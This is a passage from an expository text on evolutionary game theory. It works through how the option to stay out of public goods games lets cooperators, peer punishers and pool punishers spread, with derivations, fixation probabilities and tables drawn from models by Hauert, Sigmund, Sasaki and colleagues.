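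Local interaction can change the payoffs as well. Hauert and colleagues placed players on a grid, where they played with and imitated their neighbours, with σ = 1. Cooperators survived for any r above 2 in the optional game, but needed an r of about 3.9 in the compulsory one. At low r, however, the average payoff on the grid fell below σ, so the population would have earned more had the game not existed. In Szabó and Hauert's grid of two-player games, the average payoff was above σ.

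### When contributors get nothing back

All of this requires that contributors in small groups get back more than they put in, which is impossible under the others-only rule. Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues (2010) adopt that rule in *Social Control and the Social Contract* because it is the harder test. Under their payoffs, a defector earns on average c(1 − zⁿ⁻¹) more than a cooperator. This gap shrinks as players leave but stays positive as long as anyone participates. In the running example, it is still 0.59 when 80 per cent stay out. No mixture of the three strategies gives them equal payoffs, and any population that starts with all three returns to non-participation, whatever the value of r.

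But cooperators can still replace non-participants if the defectors have died out first. This happens in a finite population when exploration is very rare, because three strategies are then seldom present at once. Sigmund and colleagues work out the case in which players always copy a better earner and never a worse one. A single defector then always takes over a population of cooperators, and a single non-participant always takes over a population of defectors. A single cooperator among non-participants earns σ like everyone else, so she is as likely to disappear as to gain a companion. If she gains one, the two earn more than the rest and cooperation takes over. Her chance of taking over is therefore one half, compared with zero among defectors.

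The population thus spends half its time in non-participation, a quarter in cooperation and a quarter in defection. Without the option to stay out, it would spend all its time in defection.

Players average only σ in the closed cycles, but not in every optional game. In the finite population, these shares give a long-run average payoff of a quarter of (r − 1)c plus half of σ. With σ = 1, this is exactly 1, the same as staying out, but with the σ = 0.5 that Sigmund and colleagues use in their simulations, it is 0.75, or 50% more than staying out. Cooperation still ends each time a defector appears, unless punishers, who can enter from non-participation just as cooperators do, take over first.

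## How peer punishers enter through the exit option

A lone punisher among non-participants finds no partner, so she has nobody to fine and collects σ like everyone else. Her willingness to punish doesn't lower her payoff. The political scientist James Fowler was the first to argue that punishment could start this way. In *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation* (2005), he added punishers to the cycle of cooperation, defection and non-participation.

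### Fowler's model and the reply

In Fowler's model, everyone who takes part shares a single public good, instead of playing in small groups. Let x, y, z and w be the shares of cooperators, defectors, non-participants and punishers. Each participant receives v = rc(x + w)/(1 − z), so the return depends only on what fraction of the participants contribute. The payoffs are:

- for a non-participant, σ
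- for a defector, v − βw
- for a cooperator, v − c − αβw
- for a punisher, v − c − γy − αγx

Here β is the fine a defector would pay if the whole population punished. The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets the smaller fine on cooperators who don't punish.

Fowler's result requires only that all the parameters are positive, that a population of contributors earns more than σ, and that β is larger than c. A single punisher can then invade a population of non-participants, and a population of punishers is the only one that no small group of newcomers can invade. Punishers repel defectors as long as the defectors make up less than (β − c)/(β + γ) of the population, which is one third with rc = 3, c = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1. If punishers notice only a fraction q of the defectors, the condition β > c becomes qβ > c, so a heavier fine can make up for poor monitoring. Fowler concluded that the cycle should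 disappear once punishment has evolved, although his plots still show it alongside a large region from which punishers take over.

Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2006) replied in *Punishing and abstaining for public goods* with a model that specifies interactions between individual players more carefully, and they got a different answer. Hauert and colleagues later summarized two objections to the original payoffs.

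In this model, a contributor can play alone. If a single cooperator takes part and everybody else stays out, every participant contributes, so v = rc and she earns (r − 1)c. In the example that is 2, as much as she would earn if the whole population contributed. Contributors therefore invade non-participants immediately. But a joint effort requires at least two people, and investing in one is risky because the return depends on others.

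The other objection is that the fine on cooperators, αβw, doesn't depend on y. With α = 0.1, a cooperator among punishers loses 0.2 even if nobody has ever defected and so nobody could know that she would decline to punish. This fine keeps punishers ahead of cooperators in Fowler's model, which is why he could claim that any α above zero was enough. Without it, cooperators and punishers earn the same when there are no defectors, and the second-order free-rider problem returns.

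García and Traulsen use the optional game with punishment to illustrate the general principle that a model of cooperation should be based on an explicit account of the interactions.

### Why an infinite population gives no clear answer

With both faults corrected, Brandt and colleagues found that the outcome in a very large population depends on its initial mix of strategies. The population either settles into a mixture of punishers and cooperators or keeps cycling between cooperation, defection and non-participation, with no punishers.

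Rare punishers can't invade the cycle because they earn less than cooperators when there are defectors to fine. Both get the same return from the public good, but a punisher also pays γ to fine each of the (n − 1)y defectors she meets on average. She therefore earns γ(n − 1)y less than a cooperator, or 1.2y with n = 5 and γ = 0.3. (Fining cooperators as well, in groups with a defector, would only add to punishers' costs while they are very rare.) Under the replicator dynamics, the ratio of punishers to cooperators therefore can't rise. At the rest point of the optional game with r = 3 and σ = 1, where 27 per cent of the population defect, this ratio halves about every 2 units of time.

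Punishing does cost less in small groups. Suppose that 95 per cent of the population stay out and the rest are half cooperators and half defectors. A punisher then meets only 0.1 defectors per game on average, and imposing fines costs her 0.03. She earns 1.01, slightly more than the non-participants' 1, but cooperators earn 1.04. If 80 per cent stay out and the participants are again evenly split, imposing fines costs her 0.12 on average and she earns 0.98, less than if she had stayed out.

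If punishers start out common enough, defectors die out before fining them makes the punishers rare. The population then stops at some mixture of punishers and cooperators, all earning 2. As in the compulsory game, random shocks can push the punishers below the 10 per cent they need to deter defectors. Traulsen and Hauert call such a model structurally unstable, meaning that adding a little randomness can change its long-run behavior completely. The model can't predict whether punishers will usually be present or absent.

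In a finite population the number of defectors can reach zero, whereas in the replicator equation a strategy's share can become very small but never disappears, so punishers always have someone to fine and keep falling further behind the cooperators. If the last defector in a finite population disappears and the next one takes a long time to appear, punishers can spread among non-participants without paying for any fines.

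### The finite population of 2007

Hauert and colleagues studied the optional self-returning game with peer punishers added, using a population of M = 100 and the parameters n = 5, r = 3, σ = 1, γ = 0.3, β = 1 and c = 1.

When exploration is very rare, the population spends 72 per cent of the time in the all-punisher state, 14 per cent in the all-cooperator state, 9 per cent in non-participation and 5 per cent in defection, whatever its starting point. The compulsory game with the same parameters ends in near-permanent defection. In a simulation with an exploration rate of 0.001, the population cycled a few times through cooperation, defection and non-participation before punishers took over. In longer runs, punishers sometimes lost their dominance and regained it after another series of cycles.

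People can stay out of a joint effort without living as hermits. Hauert and colleagues' examples include gathering mushrooms instead of joining a hunt, and growing potatoes on one's own plot instead of adding it to a commons that overgrazing will probably ruin. They contrast these with preserving the climate, which nobody can opt out of.

The 72 per cent comes from a handful of fixation probabilities. The table gives those that matter, along with their values when players always copy a better earner and never a worse one:

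| Residents | Newcomer who can take over | Probability in the 2007 model | Probability if players always copy the better earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors | Non-participant | 0.25 | 1 |
| Non-participants | Cooperator | 0.07 | 1/2 |
| Non-participants | Punisher | 0.07 | 1/2 |
| Cooperators | Defector | 0.08 | 1 |
| Cooperators | Punisher | 0.01 | 1/M |
| Punishers | Cooperator | 0.01 | 1/M |

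All other takeovers are so unlikely that they hardly affect the result.

### Working out the shares by hand

Traulsen and Hauert derive the last column with a short calculation of what happens to a single newcomer in each of the four populations.

Three takeovers work just as they do without punishers. A single non-participant always takes over a population of defectors, a single defector always takes over a population of cooperators, and a single cooperator takes over a population of non-participants half the time.

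A punisher among non-participants has a one-half chance of spreading, the same as a cooperator, because there is nobody to fine. Defectors have no chance of spreading there, because two defectors who meet earn 0. Among defectors, a punisher earns less than they do and disappears.

Among cooperators, a punisher again has nobody to fine, so she earns the same as they do and takes over with the neutral probability 1/M. A non-participant earns 1 while the cooperators earn 2, so the non-participant disappears.

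In a population of punishers, a defector is fined four times and ends with a payoff of −1.6, while a non-participant again earns 1 to the punishers' 2, so neither can spread. A cooperator earns the same as the punishers and takes over with probability 1/M.

Now let C, D, N and P be the long-run shares of time that the population spends as all cooperators, all defectors, all non-participants and all punishers. Newcomers of each type appear equally often, so their arrival rate cancels out. Over a long period, the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it:

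- for defection, C = D
- for non-participation, D = N/2 + N/2
- for punishment, N/2 + C/M = P/M

The first two equations give C = D = N. The third then gives P = (M/2 + 1)C. Since the four shares must add up to 1, the result is

(C, D, N, P) = (2, 2, 2, M + 2)/(M + 8).

For M = 100, the population consists of punishers about 94 per cent of the time (102/108) and spends just under 2 per cent of the time in each of the other states. The punishers' share is 79 per cent for M = 20 and over 99 per cent for M = 1,000.

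One wait is the average time between two newcomers of the same type. Cooperation, defection and non-participation each last about one wait. From non-participation, the population has an even chance of moving to punishers next, so punishers take over after an average of two rounds of the cycle, or six waits. They then last M waits, because only one cooperator in M succeeds in displacing them. With M = 100, the population spends 100 waits with punishers for every six without them.

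Balancing entries and exits in the same way, with the probabilities from the 2007 column, gives shares within a percentage point of the published ones. The punishers' share is 72 per cent there instead of 94 because players often copy someone with a lower payoff. Several defectors die out in a cooperating population before one takes over, and the same is true of non-participants in a defecting population. One round of the cycle therefore takes about 22 waits instead of 3, while a punishing population lasts about 100 waits in both cases.

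### What lets punishers in, and what ends their rule

In the 2007 model, about four fifths of the takeovers by punishers start from non-participation. Most of the rest start from cooperation, and hardly any start from defection, where a lone punisher does as badly as in the compulsory game. The option to stay out helps punishers because non-participants displace the defectors, and punishers can then displace the non-participants. In an online tutorial, Hauert and colleagues call non-participation an "evolutionary junction", from which the population either starts another round of the cycle or moves to punishment.

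If non-participation were not an available strategy, a population of defectors would have almost no way to move away from defection. This explains why *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, which re-examines the same game under different assumptions about exploration, can describe non-participants as essential to cooperation even though they have a small share of the long-run distribution.

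The cost of fining has no effect on the entry of punishers, since they enter when there is nobody to fine. In the strong-imitation limit, the shares would stay the same even if each fine of 1 cost the punisher 10. A single defector among 99 punishers would still earn less than they do on average, because most of them would be in groups without her. The fine only has to be large enough to deter defectors once punishers are common, which here requires β to be above about 0.1.

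In *Stochastic evolutionary voluntary public goods game with punishment in a Quasi-birth-and-death process*, punishers fine defectors only with a certain probability. A defector saves only 0.4 by not contributing, so with β = 1, four punishers would still deter her if each fined her a little more than one time in ten.

The four-state calculation also doesn't require r to exceed 2, whereas a lasting cycle in an infinite population does. That condition lets cooperators outgrow defectors while both are present. In the four-state calculation the defectors have already gone, so a pair of contributors only has to earn more than σ. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, also point to the assumption that the pair earns more than σ, and to the assumption that staying out earns more than playing among defectors.

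The requirement that (r − 1)c exceed σ limits which rules punishers can enforce. Boyd and Richerson had shown that punishment can keep any common rule in place, even a useless one. Fowler objected that when people are free to stay out, punishers can evolve only if their rule leaves people better off than staying out. His payoffs were faulty, but this conclusion still holds when they are corrected. Suppose a ritual lowers each participant's payoff by 1 and produces nothing. Two punishers who enforced it would earn −1 each among non-participants earning 1, so they would never begin to spread.

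As in the compulsory game, punishment ends when cooperators replace the punishers by drift and defectors then replace the cooperators. With an exploration rate of 0.001 and M = 100, a population of punishers should last roughly 3,000 periods, where each player gets on average one chance per period to change strategy. A successful takeover by cooperators takes about 99 periods, nearly three times as long as a takeover of non-participants by punishers, because cooperators earn the same as the punishers they replace.

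Punishers also raise average income. In the optional game without punishers, Hauert and colleagues found 39 per cent cooperation, 48 per cent non-participation and 13 per cent defection. If we count 2 for each contributor, 1 for each non-participant and 0 for each defector, the average income is 1.26. With punishers, it is 1.81, close to the maximum of 2.

### How sensitive the result is

An earlier draft of the 2007 paper, *The Emergence of Altruistic Punishment* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007), used a fine twice as large (β = 2), a higher cost of imposing it (γ = 1) and a small fine on cooperators. Punishers still dominated 67 per cent of the time in a population of 100. In a population of 1,000 they dominated more than 80 per cent of the time, except when payoffs had very little influence on whom players copied. When payoffs have no influence, each of the four states has a probability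 of 25 per cent.

The copying rule from the earlier sections, in which a player compares herself with one other, gives a similar result. With s = 0.1 and the original payoffs, the fixation probabilities imply that the population consists of punishers about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent under the same rule in the compulsory game.

| Optional game, M = 100 | Punishers | Cooperators | Non-participants | Defectors |
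|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 model | 72% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Draft, with β = 2 and γ = 1 | 67% | 18% | 9% | 6% |
| Comparison rule with s = 0.1 | 62% | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Players always copy the better earner | 94% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2007 model without punishers | – | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| 2007 model, non-participants fined too | 40% | 24% | 28% | 8% |

Second-order punishment, which was important in Fowler's model, has almost no effect here because cooperators, defectors and punishers are seldom all present at once. In the draft, Hauert and colleagues note that the size of this fine doesn't appear in their formulas. The fine can't prevent the drift from punishers to cooperators, because that drift happens when there are no defectors.

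### Fining people for staying out

In the published paper, Hauert and colleagues reported that when punishers also fined non-participants as heavily as defectors, the punishers' share fell from 72 to 40 per cent. In the draft, they had thought that fining non-participants would not greatly affect the outcome.

The reason is that, with these fines, rare punishers no longer earn as much as non-participants. A lone punisher grouped with four non-participants still receives σ = 1, but she now pays 1.2 to fine them and ends with −0.2. The four lose 1 each, but nearly all the other non-participants keep their full payoff of 1. Two punishers in the same group would earn 1.1 each, but rare punishers seldom meet. In a very large population, they would have to reach about 14 per cent before they earned more than the non-participants. Punishers therefore face a threshold for invading non-participants,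 as they do for invading defectors. In the 2007 model, a single punisher's chance of taking over falls from 0.07 to 0.005.

Punishers then depend more on cooperators, who don't fine anybody and can still replace non-participants. Once the population cooperates, a punisher can drift to fixation with the neutral probability if a defector doesn't take over first. With the published probabilities, this route accounts for more than 60 per cent of the takeovers by punishers. This matches the draft's prediction that punishers would need cooperators as a catalyst if fining non-participants was expensive.

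When players always copy the better earner, the punishers' share falls even further, from 94 to 20 per cent. Punishers can no longer enter from non-participation, so the second balance equation becomes D = N/2 and the third becomes C/M = P/M. The solution is 20 per cent each for cooperators, defectors and punishers and 40 per cent for non-participants, however large the population.

Fining non-participants makes punishment more stable once it is established, as Hauert and colleagues point out. But even without the fine, a lone non-participant among punishers earns only half as much as they do, so the fine adds little stability. In the 2007 model, it lowers the time spent in the two contributing states from 86 to 64 per cent, because it forces non-participants to take part, and they are the players who displace defectors.

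### When people experiment often

The four-state calculation assumes that each newcomer's strategy has taken over or vanished before the next newcomer appears. According to Traulsen and Hauert, this requires an exploration rate well below 1/M², which is 0.0001 for M = 100, so the simulation with a rate of 0.001 doesn't meet the condition. During the 99 periods that cooperators need to displace punishers, about ten other newcomers appear, and some of them are defectors. Once drift has reduced punishers to less than about a tenth of the population, such a defector can spread while some punishers remain. This only slightly shortens the time that punishers dominate, because cooperators are not much more likely to reach 90 players by chance than to reach all 100. Hauert and colleagues found in simulations that the calculation stays accurate up to exploration rates of about 1/M, or 0.01 here.

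At still higher rates, the only results come from simulations. All the strategies are present most of the time, and the population no longer jumps between pure states. Without punishers, defectors do worst, and cooperators and non-participants do about equally well. With all four types, punishers still prevail.

It isn't obvious that punishers should succeed when exploration is frequent. Exploration then keeps supplying defectors, and punishers pay to fine them while cooperators don't. Punishers therefore earn less than cooperators and lose the protection they have when exploration is rare and the two earn exactly the same. But frequent exploration also keeps supplying punishers, and cooperators who replace them are soon exploited by the defectors who are always present. Fining cooperators for failing to punish would also matter more, because punishers would regularly see who fails to do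 so.

The calculation also assumes that players who experiment try each strategy equally often. People may think of joining a hunt, or of skipping it, more readily than of joining it and paying to fine those who don't help. If punishers appear only a tenth as often as each of the other types, the balance equations show that they still make up the population about 71 per cent of the time when players always copy the better earner and M = 100. If punishers appear only a hundredth as often, their share falls to about 20 per cent, and non-participation becomes the most common state, at about 40 per cent.

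## Punishment funds and sanctioning authorities

Peer punishers eventually lose out to cooperators who don't punish, and they can't identify these cooperators until somebody defects. A fund that collects its money before the game avoids this problem because everyone can see who has paid. In some models of such funds, players choose whether to pay, while in others an existing authority charges everyone who takes part.

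### What a list of payers makes possible

Sigmund and colleagues compare paying into a fund to hiring an enforcer, which many small societies do. They take their examples from *Governing the Commons*, where Elinor Ostrom describes people who pay for their own enforcement on mountain meadows, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries.

Suppose a group of four pool punishers and one cooperator plays the others-only game, with n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1. The fee G and the fine B are both 0.7. Nobody defects, so the cooperator earns 2 and the pool punishers, who have paid the fee, earn 1.3 each.

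If the fund also fines people for not paying into it, the cooperator, who isn't on the list of payers, owes 0.7 for each of the four pool punishers and ends at −0.8. Peer punishers couldn't fine her for failing to punish, because this group has no defectors.

Second-order fines deter cooperators whenever (n − 1)B exceeds G, which here requires B above 0.175. To deter defectors, (n − 1)B must exceed c + G, which requires B above 0.425, because a defector among pool punishers saves the contribution as well as the fee.

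### Pool punishers in the optional game

Sigmund and colleagues added pool punishers to the optional game, with an exit payoff of σ = 1 and a population of M = 100. They assumed that σ lies between 0 and (r − 1)c − G, which is 1.3 here, so that a group of pool punishers earns more than people who stay out. They found an exact solution for the case where exploration is very rare and players always copy a better earner.

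Without second-order punishment, the long-run shares are 2/7 each for cooperators, defectors and non-participants, and 1/7, or about 14 per cent, for pool punishers. Pool punishers have the smallest share because cooperators replace them so quickly. A lone pool punisher among non-participants finds no partner, pays no fee and earns σ, so she has a 1 in 2 chance of taking over, just as a peer punisher would. But the first cooperator to appear among pool punishers saves 0.7 and is certain to take over, whereas a cooperator among peer punishers has only a 1 in 100 chance.

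With second-order punishment, the shares are (0, 0, 0, 1). Once pool punishers have taken over, no single newcomer can do better than their 1.3:

- a cooperator ends at −0.8
- a defector receives 3, pays fines of 2.8 and ends at 0.2
- a non-participant earns 1

Simulations that began with only defectors and used an exploration rate of 0.001 also ended in a very stable regime of pool punishers. Second-order punishment thus determines whether a punishment fund succeeds, although it made almost no difference to peer punishers.

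If everyone must play, defectors win even when the fund fines cooperators. At these values, neither a lone pool punisher among defectors nor a lone defector among pool punishers is expected to spread. But pool punishers earn more than defectors only when they make up more than about 61 per cent of the population, so they must spread much further by chance than defectors must before they have the higher payoff. Under the comparison rule with s = 1, a lone pool punisher is about 40 trillion times less likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of pool punishers.

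### Peer punishers against pool punishers

Many states forbid people to take the law into their own hands, so Sigmund and colleagues also let the two kinds of punisher compete. Peer punishers don't pay into the fund, so under second-order punishment it fines them like any other non-payer, however many defectors they have punished themselves.

Without second-order punishment, the shares of cooperators, defectors, non-participants, pool punishers and peer punishers are (6, 6, 4, 1, 3M + 6)/(3M + 23). With it, only pool punishers remain. For M = 100, the results are:

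| | Without second-order punishment | With second-order punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punishers | 94.7% | 0% |
| Pool punishers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Cooperators | 1.9% | 0% |
| Defectors | 1.9% | 0% |
| Non-participants | 1.2% | 0% |
| Average income | 1.95 | 1.30 |

Pool punishers take over only after peer punishment has broken down and the population has passed through cooperation and defection to non-participation. They can't invade peer punishers directly, because a lone pool punisher pays a fee of 0.7, while her fines cost each peer punisher only 0.03 on average. From non-participation, cooperators, peer punishers and pool punishers are equally likely to take over next, but only pool punishers stay for good.

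The transition probabilities imply that a population of defectors needs about 109 waits on average to reach this final state and spends about 100 of them under peer punishers. One wait is again the average time between two newcomers of the same type. Only about half of populations pass through peer punishment on the way to the fund, and those that do spend about 200 waits there on average.

Pool punishers pay the fee in every game, so average income falls by a third, as the last row of the table shows. Players still reach this outcome because they copy whoever earns more at the time, and once there, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

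The stability also depends on an incorruptible fund. In *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society*, Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues (2013) added "corruptors", who contribute nothing to the public good and bribe the fund with half the usual fee to escape its fines. Among pool punishers, a corruptor pays only the 0.35 bribe, while each punisher pays 1.7 for the fee and the contribution, so corruptors take over. Peer punishers can resist corruptors because bribing the fund doesn't protect anyone from the fines that peer punishers impose themselves. When the fund imposed mild fines, peer punishers dominated the population about 93 per cent of the time.

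Very heavy fines made matters worse by driving out the peer punishers, who don't pay the fee, and leaving the fund as the only defence. The population then consisted of pool punishers 35 per cent of the time, non-participants 20 per cent and corruptors 19 per cent. Cooperation recovered when Abdallah and colleagues allowed a hybrid strategy of paying the fee and also fining defectors directly. Under heavy fines, the population consisted of hybrid punishers about 96 per cent of the time, even though they bear both costs.

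### Why the fund fails to start in a very large population

In principle, a heavy enough fine would let even a lone pool punisher succeed among defectors, and Abdallah and colleagues calculated how heavy it must be. A given defector shares a group with the only pool punisher with probability (n − 1)/(M − 1), so the fine must exceed (c + G)(M − 1)/(n − 1). For M = 100, this threshold is about 42, or 60 times the fine of 0.7. The threshold grows in proportion to the population, so no fine is large enough in an infinite population.

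The exit option doesn't solve this problem in an infinite population. In the self-returning game with r above 2, the shares of cooperators, defectors and non-participants follow closed cycles. A rare pool punisher gets the same return from the public good as a cooperator, but she also pays the fee whenever a game takes place. Over a full cycle, the cooperators' growth rate averages zero, so the pool punisher's is below zero by the average fee she pays. Sasaki and colleagues made this argument in 2015 for a fund with a fee of only 0.1. Even with that fee, the ratio of pool punishers to cooperators halves about every 7 units of time when the population is at the rest point of the running example. With a fee of 0.7, it halves about every unit of time.

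Second-order fines can't help a pool punisher while pool punishers are rare. The fines lower cooperators' payoff in proportion to the number of pool punishers, so cooperators lose almost nothing, but she still pays the full fee. Pool punishers take over and stay if they begin with a large enough share, but if they begin rare, they vanish and the other three strategies keep cycling.

Pool punishers succeed in the finite model because they can meet non-participants when no cooperators are present. Suppose instead that a few cooperators and a few pool punishers return from non-participation together and mostly play in pairs. With G = B = 0.7, the punisher in a mixed pair loses 0.7 through her fee, and the cooperator loses 0.7 through her fine. Two cooperators lose nothing, while two punishers lose 0.7 each. Cooperators therefore do better on average, whatever the mix.

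In a small population with rare exploration, the two types seldom return together. In a population of a million with an exploration rate of 0.001, about a thousand players try a new strategy in every period, and some of them will always be cooperators. The result that a fund can become established therefore applies better to small communities, such as the users of an irrigation system, than to large ones, such as the taxpayers of a country.

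In *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, establishing the punishment institution requires a minimum number of punishers, who share its running costs. Even with shared costs, universal defection remains stable in every case when the population is infinite.

### Neighbours instead of strangers

All these models draw groups at random from the whole population. If players instead interact with and copy their neighbours, pool punishers can protect one another by living close together.

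In *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011) placed cooperators, defectors and pool punishers at random on a square grid with equal probability. Every player took part in five overlapping groups of five. Defectors paid a fixed fine in each group that contained at least one pool punisher, and cooperators paid no fine. The multiplier on contributions was 2, which was too low for cooperators to survive without punishment.

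With a fee of 0.01, the outcome changed in steps as the fine increased. With the smallest fines, defectors took over. With somewhat larger fines, pool punishers survived in compact clusters among the defectors, and with larger fines still they filled the grid. Even heavier fines weakened the defectors so much that cooperators could survive, and cooperators spread at the expense of pool punishers because they did not pay the fee. The three strategies then kept replacing one another across the grid indefinitely.

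On a grid, pool punishers can survive without second-order fines, but they still can't spread from a single player. Szolnoki and colleagues note that one group of pool punishers can conquer a whole grid of defectors if it begins as a large enough compact cluster, but this does not explain how the cluster formed. Their results also depend on the size of the grid. For one set of parameters, a grid of 390 by 390 players ended with only pool punishers, even though the cycling mixture could invade that state. A random start produced the mixture reliably only on grids with sides longer than 1,500 players.

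Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, asked whether such a fund could sustain itself. His fund fines every defector on the grid a flat amount F and every cooperator a fraction δ of F, whether or not any pool punisher is nearby. The fund is sustainable if the fees from all pool punishers cover the cost of fining all defectors and cooperators.

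Between cooperators and pool punishers, whichever type pays more dies out. A pool punisher pays the fee, and a cooperator pays a fine of δF. In one example, the fee was 1 and cooperators paid half the full fine. The punishers disappeared when F was 1.99, leaving cooperators alongside defectors, but the cooperators disappeared when F was 2.01. The two runs looked nearly identical for the first hundred rounds.

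Cooperators and pool punishers never coexist for long in this model, so a fund can break even only after the cooperators have disappeared. Defectors harm the fund's finances less, and with r = 3.4 it could remain solvent with up to half the grid defecting.

Perc thus shows that a fund can last among neighbours, but his model is less informative about how one begins. He assumes that the fines fall on everybody from the start, even if the fees don't cover them, and suggests that loans or lobbying could make up the shortfall. This assumption removes most of the problem of how a fund emerges. In a well-mixed population with c = 1 and r = 3.4, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.32. With a fee of 1, any flat fine above 1.32 would make contributing and paying the fee better than defecting, even for the only payer in the population.

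*Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (2011) reports that pool punishers can displace both peer punishers and cooperators when punishing reduces the punisher's own payoff only slightly. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024), local interaction helps pool punishers when fines are heavy, but when fines are mild, defectors win from more starting points than in a well-mixed population.

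### When an authority already exists

In the second kind of model, the punisher is an authority that players can neither create nor abolish. Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012) used such a model to study how large an incentive has to be in *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*.

They used a very large population and the others-only rule. In a group of n, the authority has nI to spend, an amount I for each participant. It either divides penalties worth nI equally among the group's defectors or divides rewards worth nI equally among its contributors. A lone defector therefore bears the whole penalty, and a lone contributor receives the whole reward.

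In the compulsory game with punishment under the others-only rule, contributing always costs a player c. If k of her n − 1 co-players contribute and she defects, she is one of n − k defectors, and her share of the penalty is nI/(n − k). When everyone else contributes, that share is nI, so contributing gives her the higher payoff if I > c/n. When everyone else defects, her share is only I, so contributing gives her the higher payoff if I > c. With n = 5 and c = 1, the incentive per head must exceed 0.2 to keep a population of contributors from defecting, and must exceed 1, five times as much, to convert a population of defectors.

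For a population in which a share x contributes, averaging over all possible groups gives a contributor's advantage over a defector as

−c + I(1 + x + x² + … + xⁿ⁻¹).

The advantage grows with x because each defector bears a larger share of the penalty when there are fewer defectors. The population is bistable between the two thresholds.

Rewards have the same two thresholds in reverse order. A lone contributor in a group of defectors receives nI, so an incentive above c/n is enough to start cooperation. When everyone else contributes, a player who also contributes receives only I, so full cooperation requires I > c. The contributor's advantage is the same expression with 1 − x in place of x. This advantage shrinks as cooperation spreads, so when I is between c/n and c, the population settles at a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors.

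The table gives the share of players who end up contributing, for n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1. In the optional game, players pay 0.5 to enter and earn nothing if they stay out, which has the same effect as an exit payoff of σ = 0.5.

| Incentive per head | Punishment, compulsory | Punishment, optional | Rewards, compulsory | Rewards, optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | None | None | None | None |
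| 0.25 | All if at least 89% start out contributing, otherwise none | All | 11% | None |
| 0.35 | All if at least 72% do, otherwise none | All | 28% | 28% |
| 0.5 | All if at least 52% do, otherwise none | All | 48% | 48% |
| 0.7 | All if at least 30% do, otherwise none | All | 70% | 70% |
| 1.2 | All | All | All | All |

The results for the optional game allow for small random shocks, which occasionally bring a few participants back into a population where everyone stays out.

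### Why exit helps punishment more than rewards

Exit gets the population out of defection even without incentives, because defectors leave and cooperators can then return. But without incentives, defectors spread again once everyone cooperates. Punishment prevents this as soon as I exceeds c/n, because the first defector in a full group bears the entire penalty. The upper threshold no longer matters, because punishment doesn't have to turn defectors into contributors while they are the majority.

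Rewards make contributing attractive among defectors, where the option to stay out has already solved the problem. They are weak among contributors, where help is needed, because a player who defects from a group of contributors gives up only I, one fifth of the total. Rewards deter her only if I > c, whether or not people can stay out.

Over a small range of incentives, the option to leave removes the cooperation that rewards produce. With an incentive of 0.25, 11 per cent of players contribute in the compulsory game. Defectors then receive about 0.34 from the public good, which doesn't cover the entrance fee of 0.5, and contributors do no better. If players can leave, they all do, so they earn 0 instead of making a loss, but nobody contributes.

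With punishment just above the lower threshold, the population may take a long time to reach full cooperation. When most people stay out, groups are small and the authority has little to spend in each. A lone defector in a group of m participants is fined mI. With I = 0.25, the fine is 0.5 in a pair, 1 in a group of four and 1.25 in a group of five, so it exceeds the cost of contributing only when all five take part. Small groups therefore help defectors here, although they helped cooperators in the self-returning game without incentives. Cooperators have to fill the groups before the few defectors among them multiply. They will often fail, and the population then goes back through defection to non-participation until a random shock brings in almost nothing but cooperators.

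Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, classified every pattern that this model can produce. He proved that for n above 2 there is at most one mixture in which all three strategies earn the same, and that it is never stable. For punishment with the same parameters, the main stages are:

- Below 0.2, bursts of cooperation always end in non-participation.
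- Between 0.2 and 0.5, cooperation is stable, but while groups are small, even a few defectors among the returning players gain on the cooperators.
- Above 0.5, the penalty protects cooperators in pairs too, provided that enough of the returning players contribute.
- Above about 0.67, failed bursts no longer swing through defection. The returning players either spread until everyone cooperates or simply leave again.
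- Above 1, every population that contains some cooperators moves to full cooperation.

In pairs, a defector pays 2I if her partner contributes and I if her partner defects, so she expects to pay I(1 + f) when a share f of the participants contribute. This exceeds c when f is above c/I − 1. With an incentive of 0.7, cooperators gain on defectors if they make up more than about 43 per cent of the returning players.

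When players can opt out, the lasting mixture under rewards survives only if participants earn more than they would outside. Defectors in the mixture receive rcx from the public good, so x must exceed σ/(rc), which is one sixth here. An incentive of about 0.28 is enough to reach that share.

Sasaki points out that exit reverses a common prediction about bistable games. Models usually predict that a population repeatedly disturbed by chance will spend most of its time in the state reachable from more starting points. In the compulsory game with an incentive of 0.25, that state is defection, since cooperation needs a starting share of 89 per cent. With exit, the population ends in cooperation, which also gives everyone a higher income.

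The lower threshold c/n falls as groups grow, to 0.02 per head in a group of 50, because more people share the cost of the same threat. The authority must still be able to impose a penalty of at least c on a single defector.

The main result doesn't depend on dividing the penalty in exactly this way. Sasaki and colleagues obtained it when the authority punishes only one defector as an example, much as old navies beat the slowest sailor. They also obtained it when each punishment takes up time the authority could have spent catching others, when individual penalties are capped, and when contributors share in the return on their own contributions. In all these versions, a defector expects a lighter penalty when there are many other defectors.

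### Charging for the authority at the door

So far the players have not had to pay for the authority's budget. In the "user-pays" version of the model, the entrance fee rises from σ to σ + aI, where a is the amount participants must pay for each unit of incentive. If a = 1 and σ = 0.5, punishment lowers everyone's income even when nobody defects, because participants pay for enforcement they never use. Their income is 1.5 − I, so the best incentive is just above 0.2, which leaves each player with almost 1.3.

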